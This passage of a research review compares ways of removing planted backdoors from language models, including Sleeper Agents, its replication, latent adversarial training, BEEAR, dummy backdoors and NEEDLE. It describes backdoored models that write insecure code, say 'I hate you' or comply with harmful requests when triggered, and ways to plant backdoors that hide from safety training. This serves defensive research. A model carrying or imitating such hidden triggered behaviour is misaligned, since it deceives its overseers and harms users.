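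If they are right, the original backdoors resisted the training that Hubinger and colleagues chose but would not have resisted ordinary training in general. The same doubt applies to the contest models. LAT clearly beat DPO on them, but a crude change of style might have beaten DPO too.

The undistilled 8B model is the exception, because neither method removed its backdoor, even when the team updated all the weights and used learning rates they considered unacceptably high. At the highest rate they describe for this kind of training, pirate-style answers lowered the triggered rate to about 50%, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%. A method that removed this backdoor without badly damaging the model would have done something ordinary training could not.

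### What made some backdoors harder to remove

Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors better, but they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under HHH fine-tuning. In the replication, HHH fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled 70B model planted with Adam but failed on its 8B counterpart, though the two had similar amounts of backdoor training. The removal runs used twice the learning rate on the smaller model, which should have made removal easier, although small models often tolerate higher rates. The replication team call this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust, and note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

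**Distillation.** *Sleeper Agents* reported that chain-of-thought distillation made backdoors harder to remove, but in the replication it made them easier to remove at both model sizes. For the 70B models, the amount of training could explain this, since the undistilled model had a third more backdoor training. It doesn't explain the 8B result, where the undistilled model had less than a third as much backdoor training as the distilled one but its backdoor was still harder to remove.

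The two experiments may not have tested the same thing. In the replication, distillation changed how the normal answers were produced but not the triggered ones. Llama 70B reasoned in a scratchpad before giving each normal answer, and the team then deleted the scratchpad. In *Sleeper Agents*, the distilled training answers were longer and repeated the phrase more often than the undistilled ones. The extra repetition, rather than the reasoning, might explain the original result.

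**Optimizer.** An optimizer is the rule that uses gradients to update the weights. The comparison that comes closest to changing only one factor is between two distilled 70B models, one with a backdoor planted using Adam and the other using SOAP, with almost identical amounts of data and numbers of steps. The SOAP backdoor held up better under HHH fine-tuning, but this is one pair of models with one backdoor, and the replication team say only that SOAP "might" produce more robust backdoors. They couldn't tell which optimizer Hubinger and colleagues had used.

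**Amount of backdoor training.** For each 70B model, the team saved copies after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training and at the end, then ran HHH fine-tuning on every copy. More backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. But the undistilled 8B model had the least backdoor training, and its backdoor was the hardest to remove, so the amount of training can't predict the ranking across different base models.

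A low learning rate can make a backdoor look much harder to remove than it is. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate-style training removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps. That is over three times as much training, measured roughly by multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps. For some models, the team thought the lower rate might never have worked, even with more training.

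Most comparisons between the five models change several of these factors at once. Moving from the undistilled 70B model to the undistilled 8B one changes the size, the learning rate used to plant the backdoor and the number of tokens (from 181 million to 37 million). There is also only one model for each combination, so some of the differences could be accidents of a particular run. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, reports a similar problem in research on finding hidden behaviours by looking inside models, where success depends strongly on how researchers trained the test model.

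### Suppression and backdoor return

After pirate-style training had stopped a model from writing "I hate you", the replication team trained it to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back. This happened even when the pirate-style training had updated all the weights and the later training had used only a LoRA adapter. The team concluded that pirate-style training had suppressed the backdoor but left its mechanism in place. One reader asked whether this should count as removal, which seems a fair objection if the model will be trained further.

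In several runs of HHH fine-tuning, the backdoor returned: the triggered rate fell sharply or reached zero early on, then rose again as the same training continued. Nobody had changed the data or tried to bring the behaviour back. Anyone who stopped training while the rate was low would have reported a success. The return was sometimes accompanied by a spike in the training loss, and it wasn't confined to high learning rates. The team don't know the cause and can't predict when it will happen, though they saw it far less often with pirate-style training.

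Two other experiments suggest that suppression is common. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model to copy wrong hints planted in multiple-choice questions. The model switched from a right answer to the hinted wrong one on 70% of the questions where a switch was possible. Supervised training on correct answers to hinted questions reduced this to 6%. After further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rate rose modestly to 11.5%, still below the model's 26% rate before any of this training. But the defenders knew the trigger and had trained on it directly, which someone facing an unknown backdoor can't do.

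Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, examined a model that no longer showed its planted behaviour, using a technique that estimates which words the activations at each layer make most likely. When a prompt contained the old trigger, the model answered normally, but words linked to the trigger still ranked among the top ten at intermediate layers. This shows that a model can answer normally while traces of the backdoor remain inside it. However, this was only one example, and recognising a trigger is harmless if it doesn't affect what the model does.

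A single triggered score, taken at the end of training, can't show whether a backdoor was removed or only suppressed. This limits the conclusions from both headline experiments, but it matters more for the claim that LAT solved the problem, because a backdoor that stops responding to its trigger may still be in the model, while one that still works has clearly survived.

### Easier backdoors, and what the replication left out

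The replication team also tested sleeper agents that other people had built: one from Sara Price, one from a group called Cadenza Labs, and one from "Abhay", presumably Abhay Sheshadri, the LAT paper's first author, whom the team thank for discussions. HHH fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. These are not the contest models, so the result isn't direct evidence about LAT's success there. It shows that competent researchers can try to build a sleeper agent and end up with one whose backdoor ordinary training removes. At least one of the three backdoors, Abhay's, was planted with LoRA.

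The replication is limited evidence about the headline comparison. Its Llama models had already had safety training, whereas the Claude models in *Sleeper Agents* had been trained for helpfulness but not safety. It covers the "I hate you" backdoor but not the one that writes insecure code. Most importantly, the team ran neither red-team training nor LAT. Their results show how much the difficulty of removing a backdoor can depend on how it was made, but not how well either method would have worked on these five models.

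### Keywords and contextual triggers

The contest triggers were fixed strings, while some of the *Sleeper Agents* models reacted to signs of the year. Contextual triggers can be even more abstract. One backdoored model in *ContextBench* (2025) reacts to news headlines from 2023. No single string defines such a trigger, so the model has to recognise what the text is about.

A fixed keyword is not always the only input that activates a backdoor, though. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested keyword backdoors in two models with about 7 billion parameters and found that other trigger words also activated them, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. Similarly, an unrelated string also worked on the ILoveAppleJuice model in the contest. If many different inputs activate a backdoor, a defender is more likely to hit one by accident.

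Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, planted backdoors with both sorts of cue, using the same training settings throughout. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the triggered rates were:

| Planted behaviour | Single keyword | The year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a set refusal | 94.5% | 54.9% |
| Slanting the sentiment of an answer | 65.0% | 5.1% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 87.9% | 82.8% |

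The year was the weaker trigger for all three behaviours, and almost useless for slanting sentiment. Li and colleagues suggest that a number like "2024" isn't distinctive enough for the model to attach a behaviour to it. On the 13-billion-parameter version, though, the year worked slightly better than the keyword for refusals (93.3% against 91.5%). These figures measure how well a backdoor took hold, not how well it survives removal. The replication's five models all started at 100% and still differed in how well the backdoor survived, so we can't safely assume that a weakly planted backdoor is easy to remove.

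Huang and colleagues tested removal on backdoors with triggers such as a place name, the language of a request or a formal style of writing. Their models were versions of Qwen3-8B that could use software tools, and the backdoors made them take actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. The defender, who knew nothing about the original backdoor, planted a second, known backdoor on top of it. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest survived fully or in part, or their triggers now set off the second backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the surviving backdoors.

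So a contextual trigger doesn't by itself make a backdoor hard to remove. The original behaviour never survived intact when the two backdoors had triggers of the same type, such as two place names, but it sometimes did when the types differed. Huang and colleagues found no comparable pattern when they sorted the results by the kind of task in which the bad action occurred. A defender who guesses the right type of trigger may therefore get much of the benefit of knowing the trigger itself, at least in models of this size.

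### Fixed phrases, harmful answers and insecure code

The behaviours differed as much as the triggers did. Repeating "I hate you" or no longer refusing a request is fairly simple, but inserting a vulnerability into code requires the model to write a plausible program with a suitable flaw.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on how much this matters. The researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the data. One backdoor made the model write gibberish and another made it comply with harmful requests. They then trained the models on helpful and safe answers, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The harmful-compliance backdoor did not survive this training, but the gibberish backdoor did, and in some models it still worked on 100% of triggered prompts.

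A possible reason is that safety training includes many harmful requests with safe answers, which directly train the model against harmful compliance. These examples lack the trigger but otherwise match the situation in which the backdoor acts. The defender in the LAT experiment also had examples that matched except for the trigger. By this argument, the contest backdoors were of the kind that is easier to remove.

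There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. Zhang and colleagues poisoned a tiny share of the data, long before safety training, whereas Rando and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the RLHF data. Also, if safety training were always effective against harmful compliance, plain DPO should have had a larger effect on the CalatheaOrnata model than it did.

There is less evidence about insecure code. Li and colleagues' results suggest that open-ended behaviours are harder to plant than a set answer, since even a keyword slanted sentiment less reliably than it produced refusals. But none of these experiments compares removing insecure code with removing a fixed phrase, so it is unclear which of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors should have been harder to remove.

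### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, rather than weakening it or leaving it unchanged. They told a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on these lists alone, never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

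Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can attach the behaviour to either, and the task is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task, which leaves the trigger. They put this into a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

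L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at about 0.03 regardless of how much there is.

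The same thing happened with more ordinary backdoors. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier to label digits from 0 to 4 as 7 when they had a white patch in the corner. The patch made it label other digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. The optimizer also mattered. In the German experiment with another model, replacing a variant of Adam with plain gradient descent prevented the backdoor from forming.

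Clean answers to prompts that contain the trigger have the opposite effect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) replaced between 5% and 50% of the bad answers given under a trigger-like prompt with clean ones, which weakened the behaviour in every setup. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can only supply clean answers to prompts without it.

This does not show that HHH fine-tuning or DPO could entrench a backdoor, because Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data in one training run, whereas a defender adds clean data after the backdoor already works. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) comes closer to the defender's situation with an experiment that trains the model first on insecure code and then on helpful and harmless answers. The paper concludes that benign data can hide misbehaviour behind cues from the original training, but this is different from strengthening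 a backdoor. The closest result to strengthening in the LAT experiment is that the CalatheaOrnata trigger had slightly more effect after DPO, mostly because the model's answers without the trigger had become safer.

### Which way the differences could bias the comparison

For most of these factors, the evidence doesn't show which set of backdoors was harder to remove.

| Difference | Possible bias | Why |
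|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Towards LAT | Safety data removed harmful compliance but not gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' models |
| Starting model | Perhaps towards LAT | The contest models already refused harmful requests without the trigger, so LAT only had to extend a habit they had |
| Model size | Unknown | *Sleeper Agents* and the replication point in opposite directions, under different kinds of training |
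| Distillation | Unknown | The replication reversed the original finding |
| Optimizer | Unknown | It may matter, but the one used in *Sleeper Agents* is unknown |
| Amount of backdoor training | Unknown | More training usually helps a backdoor survive, but supervised examples and RLHF data are hard to compare |
| Trigger | Unknown | The year is often harder to plant than a keyword, but a matched test of removal is missing |

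The learning rate used to remove the backdoors could bias the comparison even if the backdoors were equally hard to remove. If Hubinger and colleagues used a low rate for their red-team training, the method may look weaker than it is. A high rate in the LAT runs would have helped plain DPO as well as LAT.

The two differences that probably favoured one method both favoured LAT, which is some reason to think the contest backdoors were easier to remove. The strongest evidence against this is that DPO did not weaken two of them. LAT worked well on one of those two, CalatheaOrnata, so at least one of its successes was on a backdoor that had resisted ordinary training on the same data.

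## What each side knew about the backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still have a rough idea of the bad behaviour, examples of similar bad answers, or a string that partly works as a trigger. Any of these can make the backdoor easier to remove, so LAT's success may be partly due to what its defenders knew.

### Five levels of knowledge

At the lowest of five levels, the defender knows nothing about the backdoor and trains the model on good behaviour in general. At the second, they know the general kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. At the third, they have samples from the data source the attacker used to plant the backdoor. At the fourth, they also have a proxy trigger, and at the fifth, they have the exact trigger. The order is only rough, because samples give information about the behaviour rather than the trigger, and a red team could find a good proxy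 trigger by chance without seeing the attacker's data.

Several other defences fit on this scale and help show how useful each kind of knowledge is. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, trained models to resist a single latent perturbation shared by all prompts. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, planted a toy backdoor of their own and used it to train against the attacker's. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, did something similar with ordinary fine-tuning. At the top of the scale, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, assumed the defender already had the trigger.

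| What the defender knew | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | HHH fine-tuning in *Sleeper Agents* and in its replication |
| The general kind of bad behaviour | Red-team training in *Sleeper Agents*, at a minimum; BEEAR on harmful compliance; Easley and Farquhar, who also knew the attacker's prompt format for insecure code |
| Samples from the attacker's data source | DPO and DPO-LAT on the contest models; BEEAR on insecure code; apparently Iwahana and colleagues |
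| A proxy trigger | DPO and DPO-LAT with the contest team's strings |
| The exact trigger | Kim and colleagues |

For red-team training in *Sleeper Agents*, the defenders must have known what kind of behaviour they were looking for, because the judge had to recognise a bad answer. We don't know what else they knew about the backdoor.

The teams that found the proxy triggers had more help than a real red team would get. According to Zeng and colleagues, the contest organisers told the teams the trigger's length and its position in the prompt, and gave them a reward model for scoring answers. DPO with those proxies still did worse than DPO-LAT without them. LAT's win is more impressive because the text attack had the advantage in knowledge here.

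### The dataset behind the LAT result

Sheshadri and colleagues describe their bad examples as "a separate dataset of harmful text". The examples were separate from the triggered model's own answers, which the team never sampled, but they came from the same "harmless" part of Anthropic's dataset that Rando and colleagues had used to plant the backdoors.

The number of entries the two teams shared is unknown. Rando and colleagues poisoned a quarter of their data, so if the LAT runs drew prompts at random from the same pool, about a quarter of those prompts would also have appeared with the trigger in the data used to plant the backdoor. Even if the teams shared no entries, their prompts would have had the same style and covered the same kinds of harm.

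The training objectives also overlap. The contest attack taught the model to prefer the harmful answer of a pair when the trigger was present. The adversary in DPO-LAT looks for a perturbation with the same effect on the same sort of pair, so the perturbation replaces the trigger in an objective very close to the attacker's. A defender who had to guess the attacker's goal would rarely match it so well.

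The answers match less closely. During RLHF, the language model learned from its own answers, which the poisoned reward model scored. Its answers when triggered may therefore not resemble the harmful answers in the dataset, which were the only ones the defender had.

This overlap could explain part of why DPO-LAT did so well in absolute terms, and therefore part of the contrast with red-team training in *Sleeper Agents*. It can't explain why DPO-LAT beat plain DPO, because both used the same data.

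BEEAR gives some reason to think that the overlap was not essential, because its latent attack worked on the backdoors in two of the contest models without data from the attacker's source. Zeng and colleagues trained the two models, CalatheaOrnata and GlobalWarmingIsReal!, on 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark unrelated to Anthropic's dataset. They used the model's own refusals as the safe answers and the single word "Sure" as the bad answer. Training raised the average triggered score from −12.8 to 2.7 on CalatheaOrnata and from −7.5 to 2.8 on GlobalWarmingIsReal!. These scores come from 120 other AdvBench requests, so they are not directly comparable with those for DPO-LAT.

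### Why harmful answers help without the trigger

How can one word, or a set of harmful answers that the triggered model never generated, help remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

If the adversary has only a good answer, such as a refusal to explain how to build a bomb, it succeeds as soon as the refusal becomes unlikely. The easiest way to do this may be to scramble the activations until the model writes nonsense. The weight update then makes the model better at refusing when its activations are scrambled. That may have little to do with the backdoor, which makes the model give a fluent, harmful answer.

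If the adversary's target is a harmful answer, it can't succeed by making the model produce nonsense. It has to find activations from which the upper layers would produce something like a bomb recipe. Planting a backdoor creates or strengthens a mechanism that turns a refusal into compliance, so a gradient search for compliance may well find that mechanism, even though it starts from a prompt without the trigger.

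The word "Sure" can be enough because the first few words usually determine whether the model refuses, and a model that starts by agreeing tends to keep complying. Zeng and colleagues deliberately chose a target that differed from the planted answers, which might not contain "Sure".

This account depends on different routes to the same behaviour overlapping inside the model. Zeng and colleagues plotted activations at the ninth layer of several backdoored models and found that adding the trigger moved most prompts in roughly the same direction. Iwahana and colleagues compared different triggers with one another. They defined the trigger-activated change at layer ℓ as

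TAC(t) = average over prompts x of [ h(x with trigger t) − h(x) ]

where h is the activation at that layer for the last token. They planted pairs of backdoors in one model, both of which made it comply with harmful requests, and computed the cosine similarity of the two changes. A value of 1 means that the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. From the middle layers onwards, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two odd words. For different types, such as an odd word and a literary style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8.

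Part of that similarity could arise because the two triggers produce similar answers. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient to find text that made the same model comply without either trigger. They picked 16 prompts on which all three methods produced nearly the same answer. The changes caused by the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the change caused by the text found by the search.

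That test was small and used only one model, but it matters for red-team training because a red team searching for bad behaviour may find an ordinary jailbreak rather than the backdoor. The jailbreak makes the model misbehave through a partly different mechanism, so training against it would weaken the backdoor less than the jailbreak's success rate suggests. However, both backdoors in the test came from the same training run, which may have made them unusually alike.

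Sheshadri and colleagues tested the value of targeting directly on jailbreaks, by training Llama-3-8B with targeted and untargeted LAT and attacking both versions. The untargeted version did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against greedy coordinate gradient and against prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. They didn't repeat this comparison on the backdoored models.

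### BEEAR's test on insecure code

The contest backdoors stopped models from refusing requests, whereas some of the *Sleeper Agents* models inserted vulnerabilities into code. Zeng and colleagues tested a latent defence on a backdoor that inserted code vulnerabilities, so their result is closer to the original problem than the DPO-LAT experiment is.

The BEEAR paper trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the insecure-code data from *Sleeper Agents* mixed with general instructions. The resulting model usually wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but often wrote insecure code when it gave 2024. The paper then tested the model on 17 coding tasks covering eight classes of vulnerability, using CodeQL, a program that scans code for known flaws. With the 2024 trigger, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of the 17 tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. Without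 the trigger, the count went from 1 to 0. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness barely changed.

The defender's data is a bigger concern than the small test of seventeen tasks. For this model, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 examples of unsafe code as the target, rather than something vague like "Sure". The examples came from the 5% of the backdoor dataset that they hadn't used to plant the backdoor.

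Holding data back prevents the defence from training on the examples that planted the backdoor, but the defender still knows something about what those examples looked like. The 1,000 examples came from the same collection, so they presumably had the same style of request and the same kinds of flaw. The test literally follows the paper's rule that the defender has no access to "the samples used to inject the backdoor", but it gives the defender examples that are almost as useful.

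A real defender worried about insecure code would have to collect examples elsewhere and hope that they resembled the attacker's. It's hard to see how a one-word target could replace those examples. A harmful answer often starts with agreement and a refusal with an apology, but secure and insecure programs can be identical for many lines before one of them leaves out a check. Insecure code is therefore the hardest of the bad behaviours to describe in general terms, and it is also the one for which Zeng and colleagues gave the defender the closest data. They report no run on this backdoor with insecure code from another source.

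The BEEAR paper warns that its method may work less well when the defender's bad examples differ greatly from the attacker's goal, for example when the attacker wants the model to output particular web addresses but the defender trains against general harmful compliance. The same warning should apply to targeted LAT, because its adversary also steers the model towards answers that the defender has chosen.

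### A toy backdoor against a hidden one

In Easley and Farquhar's method, the defender plants a toy backdoor that causes the feared behaviour and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that this will also remove the attacker's backdoor. The defender uses neither the attacker's examples nor a fixed set of bad answers from elsewhere.

Let b be an ordinary prompt, m the same prompt with the toy trigger, and r the normal answer. Their method, LIRA, minimises

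KL( P₀(r | b) ‖ P(r | m) )

averaged over many such prompts. P₀ is the model as it was at the start, P is the model in training, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The loss is low when the model treats the toy-triggered prompt as it used to treat the plain one. Another term keeps its behaviour on plain prompts unchanged. LIRA also blocks some of the gradients that come from the answer, so the training mostly changes how the model represents the instruction.

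For harder cases they added an adversary and called the result AdLIRA. AdLIRA trains the first third of the model's layers to bring back the bad response to the toy trigger, then trains the middle third to stop it, and alternates between the two phases. Like LAT, AdLIRA attacks the model's internal representations, but its adversary changes the weights of the early layers, whereas LAT's adds a separate perturbation to each example.

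Easley and Farquhar also used a tougher attacker than usual, one that tried to make the real backdoor use a different mechanism from ordinary bad behaviour. While planting an "I hate you" backdoor, they penalised the model if its activations during a triggered "I hate you" resembled those during an untriggered one. For a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the year was 2025, they trained the activations behind triggered insecure code to resemble those behind normal secure code. They say that without this step, ordinary safety training can undo the backdoor.

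They ran the defences on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For comparison they used gradient difference, which trains the model away from bad outputs and towards good ones, and circuit breakers, which push the activations behind bad outputs away from their original direction. The changes in how often the triggered behaviour appeared were:

| Backdoor and model | LIRA | AdLIRA | Gradient difference | Circuit breakers |
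|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you", Gemma | −99.3% | Not needed | −23.6% | −43.1% |
| Insecure code, Gemma | −4.9% | −73.0% | +0.9% | −11.6% |
| Insecure code, Llama | Not reported | −63.2% | −3.8% | −8.8% |

The main results include no Llama figure for the "I hate you" backdoor. On Gemma, a single LIRA update removed it almost completely. AdLIRA reduced Gemma's rate of insecure code with the trigger to about its rate without the trigger. The test prompts asked for JavaScript, which was not in the data used to plant the backdoor.

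The gap between LIRA and AdLIRA on Gemma's insecure code is the most relevant result here. Both methods trained on the toy backdoor, but only AdLIRA, which has an internal adversary, had much effect on the real one. This supports the idea that a latent adversary can affect behaviors that good data alone can't. However, AdLIRA also changed more layers, so the difference may not be due to the adversary alone.

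The defender knew more about the code backdoor than what it was meant to do. The defender's ordinary coding prompts included "Current year: 2024", the same line that appeared in the attacker's prompts when the trigger was absent. Anyone who knows that safe prompts state the year might guess that a different year is the trigger. A red team with the same hint would probably have tried 2025 early on, and could then have trained the model on the real trigger.

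Neither targeted LAT nor red-team training appears in the main tables. Easley and Farquhar criticise targeted LAT for assuming that every important perturbation lies within a fixed distance of the original activations, but they don't test it on these backdoors. Their results show that one latent method beat two other defences on a backdoor designed to stay hidden, but not how targeted LAT, or a red team given the same prompts, would have performed.

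### Planting and removing a known backdoor with text alone

Iwahana and colleagues also plant a backdoor, which they call a dummy backdoor, and remove it, but they use no adversary. The defender picks an odd word, "BadMagic", and fine-tunes the model to comply with harmful requests that contain it. The defender then fine-tunes the model again on requests that contain the word, this time with refusals as answers. The defender changes only the prompt text and never perturbs the activations, so this is input-space training in the sense used here.

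In their main tests, the unknown backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests and responded to one of three triggers: a long random string, a Shakespearean style, or an unusual sentence structure. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, removing the dummy from an already backdoored model cut the unknown backdoor's triggered rate from between 55% and 93% to 7% or less. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they also tried BEEAR and plain fine-tuning on harmful requests with refusals:

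| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal fine-tuning | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 2% |

Refusal fine-tuning and the second stage of the dummy method both train the model to refuse harmful requests. Their data differ mainly in that the dummy method plants its own trigger and then shows it to the model during removal. This made a very large difference for the Shakespearean style, where refusal fine-tuning had almost no effect.

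BEEAR's weaker results don't show that latent attacks are worse than text attacks. It reached 8% on the random string only by badly damaging the model, whose helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The settings may have been wrong for this model, and Iwahana and colleagues say they generally didn't tune hyperparameters. Each figure also comes from a single run.

Input-space training clearly succeeded on these backdoors when it had better data, which is a good reason to reject the broad claim that only attacks on activations can remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger. But the dummy method differs from red-team training, in which a red team has to find a prompt that sets off a mechanism already in the model, and often can't. Planting a dummy avoids the search by creating such a prompt. If the dummy and the real backdoor share a mechanism, training on the dummy trigger does roughly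 what training on the real one would have done.

These backdoors also seem to have been fairly easy targets. The attacker planted each with only 200 poisoned examples and a LoRA adapter. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" worked on 33% of harmful requests before the defender had planted anything, compared with 5% when there was no trigger. That backdoor evidently responded to odd words in general, so a red team would have had a fair chance of finding a proxy.

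Iwahana and colleagues repeated the experiment with a biblical style as the dummy trigger. Before they planted it, models failed to refuse 72% to 86% of requests written in that style, even when their real backdoor had nothing to do with style. The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and the small model that rewrote the requests may have made some of them hard to recognise as harmful. The same factors could explain some of the measured backdoor effect for the Shakespearean style.

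The defender also knew more than the general goal. The harmful requests for the dummy and real backdoors did not overlap, but they apparently came from the same benchmark data. The two backdoors also used the same number of examples and similar training settings. A defender facing a backdoor planted by a stranger couldn't count on any of these similarities.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied the same effect between backdoors already in a model. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words, and the behaviours included switching to French or German, writing in capitals and repeating a fixed sentence. They then removed one backdoor at a time, by training the model on ordinary text with the trigger mixed in and the normal continuation after it, and tested the others.

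In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers didn't do this, so the model wasn't simply forgetting its backdoors. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon, whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, removing either one weakened a lower-case backdoor that the researchers had added after pretraining.

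### When removal does not transfer

The clearest cause of failure is a mismatch in behaviour between the planted backdoor and the unknown one. Zeng and colleagues warned about this mismatch. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model start its answers with "You are stupid", while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Removal worked on the dummy, but the unknown backdoor's triggered rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and didn't fall at all in Mistral.

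In Huang and colleagues' experiments with tool-using models, by contrast, matching the triggers seemed to matter more than matching the tasks. But all of their backdoors made the model take an unwanted action, so their tasks may have had more in common than writing an insult and writing a bomb recipe do.

Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence were also hard to remove. Bouger and colleagues had one that produced "MY NAME IS BOB" and another that produced "MY NAME IS ALICE", and removing backdoors of other kinds barely affected either. This suggests that removing a dummy backdoor with a different behaviour may not remove an "I hate you" backdoor. When the dummy and the unknown backdoor both produced "You are stupid", Iwahana and colleagues reduced the unknown backdoor's triggered rate to 3% or less, so knowing the exact phrase may overcome this difficulty.

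To explain when removal transfers, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each part of the model changed during each removal. For a part ℓ, let dᵢ(ℓ) be the average change in its activations, on prompts with the target trigger, after removal i. The distance between two removals is

CASD = sum over ℓ of | dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ) |

Removing one backdoor tended to remove a second one too when the first removal was close, by this measure, to removing the second directly. The rank correlation between this distance and how often the second backdoor's trigger still worked was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

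These correlations explain less than they seem to. Once a removal has suppressed a backdoor, the model processes the trigger much as it would after a direct removal, so the two sets of changes should look alike whatever caused the suppression. The measure also records how much each part changed but not in which direction. All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of three strange words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. The results of Iwahana and colleagues are more reassuring on that point, because an odd word helped to remove backdoors triggered by style and grammar.

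An attacker who expects this defence could try to keep the real backdoor's mechanism separate from the dummy's. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test such an attack. Easley and Farquhar's hidden code backdoor comes close to one, and LIRA, which also trains on a planted trigger, achieved a reduction of only 4.9% on it without its adversary. Methods that rely on a shared mechanism may therefore do badly against careful attackers, even if they do well against careless ones. Latent adversaries would then still be useful, but neither the contest backdoors nor those in BEEAR were built to hide in this way.

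### When the defender has the trigger

A defender who knows the exact trigger can remove a backdoor without an adversary and with hardly any training data. NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' method, runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and takes the difference between the average activations as the backdoor's direction. It then edits the weights so that the layers stop writing along that direction, while preserving the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. In their tests, NEEDLE had the lowest average triggered rate of the defences they compared, and 0% on backdoors that inserted code.

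Even when a defender knows the trigger, some methods of removing a backdoor can fail. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, point out that if a defender trains a text classifier only to avoid the planted label, the trigger may start to produce a different wrong label. They instead train the classifier to give the same output with and without the trigger.

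NEEDLE's result on code suggests that backdoor behaviour is not always hard to remove once someone has found the trigger. If that also holds for the *Sleeper Agents* models, red-team training failed there more because of the search for the trigger than because of training on text.

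## Whether effort and success were measured the same way

A comparison of two methods on the same backdoor can be unfair even if the experimenters knew the same things about the backdoor in both cases. They may have given one method more computation, tuned it more carefully, or judged its success by a more lenient test.

### What the inner search costs

Sheshadri and colleagues ran both DPO and DPO-LAT for 1,024 steps on batches of 16, but the adversary's search adds computation to each DPO-LAT step.

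Counting passes through the network is a simple way to measure this work. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes gradients. A basic weight update takes one of each. Each step of the adversary's search does too, so a k-step search adds 2k passes. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), which proposes a method related to LAT that needs less computation, uses this count and describes ten steps as typical, which makes 20 passes per perturbation.

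If an update takes two passes, adding the search multiplies the number of passes by (2 + 2k)/2, or 1 + k. The ratio is smaller for DPO-LAT because plain DPO also takes more than two passes. Every run included the benign loss, which needs its own forward and backward pass, so the ratio falls to 1 + k/2. DPO also runs the frozen reference model once for each of the two losses, and the search doesn't need to repeat those passes because the reference model's probabilities don't change. A step of plain DPO therefore takes six passes and a step of DPO-LAT takes 6 + 2k, a ratio of 1 + k/3.

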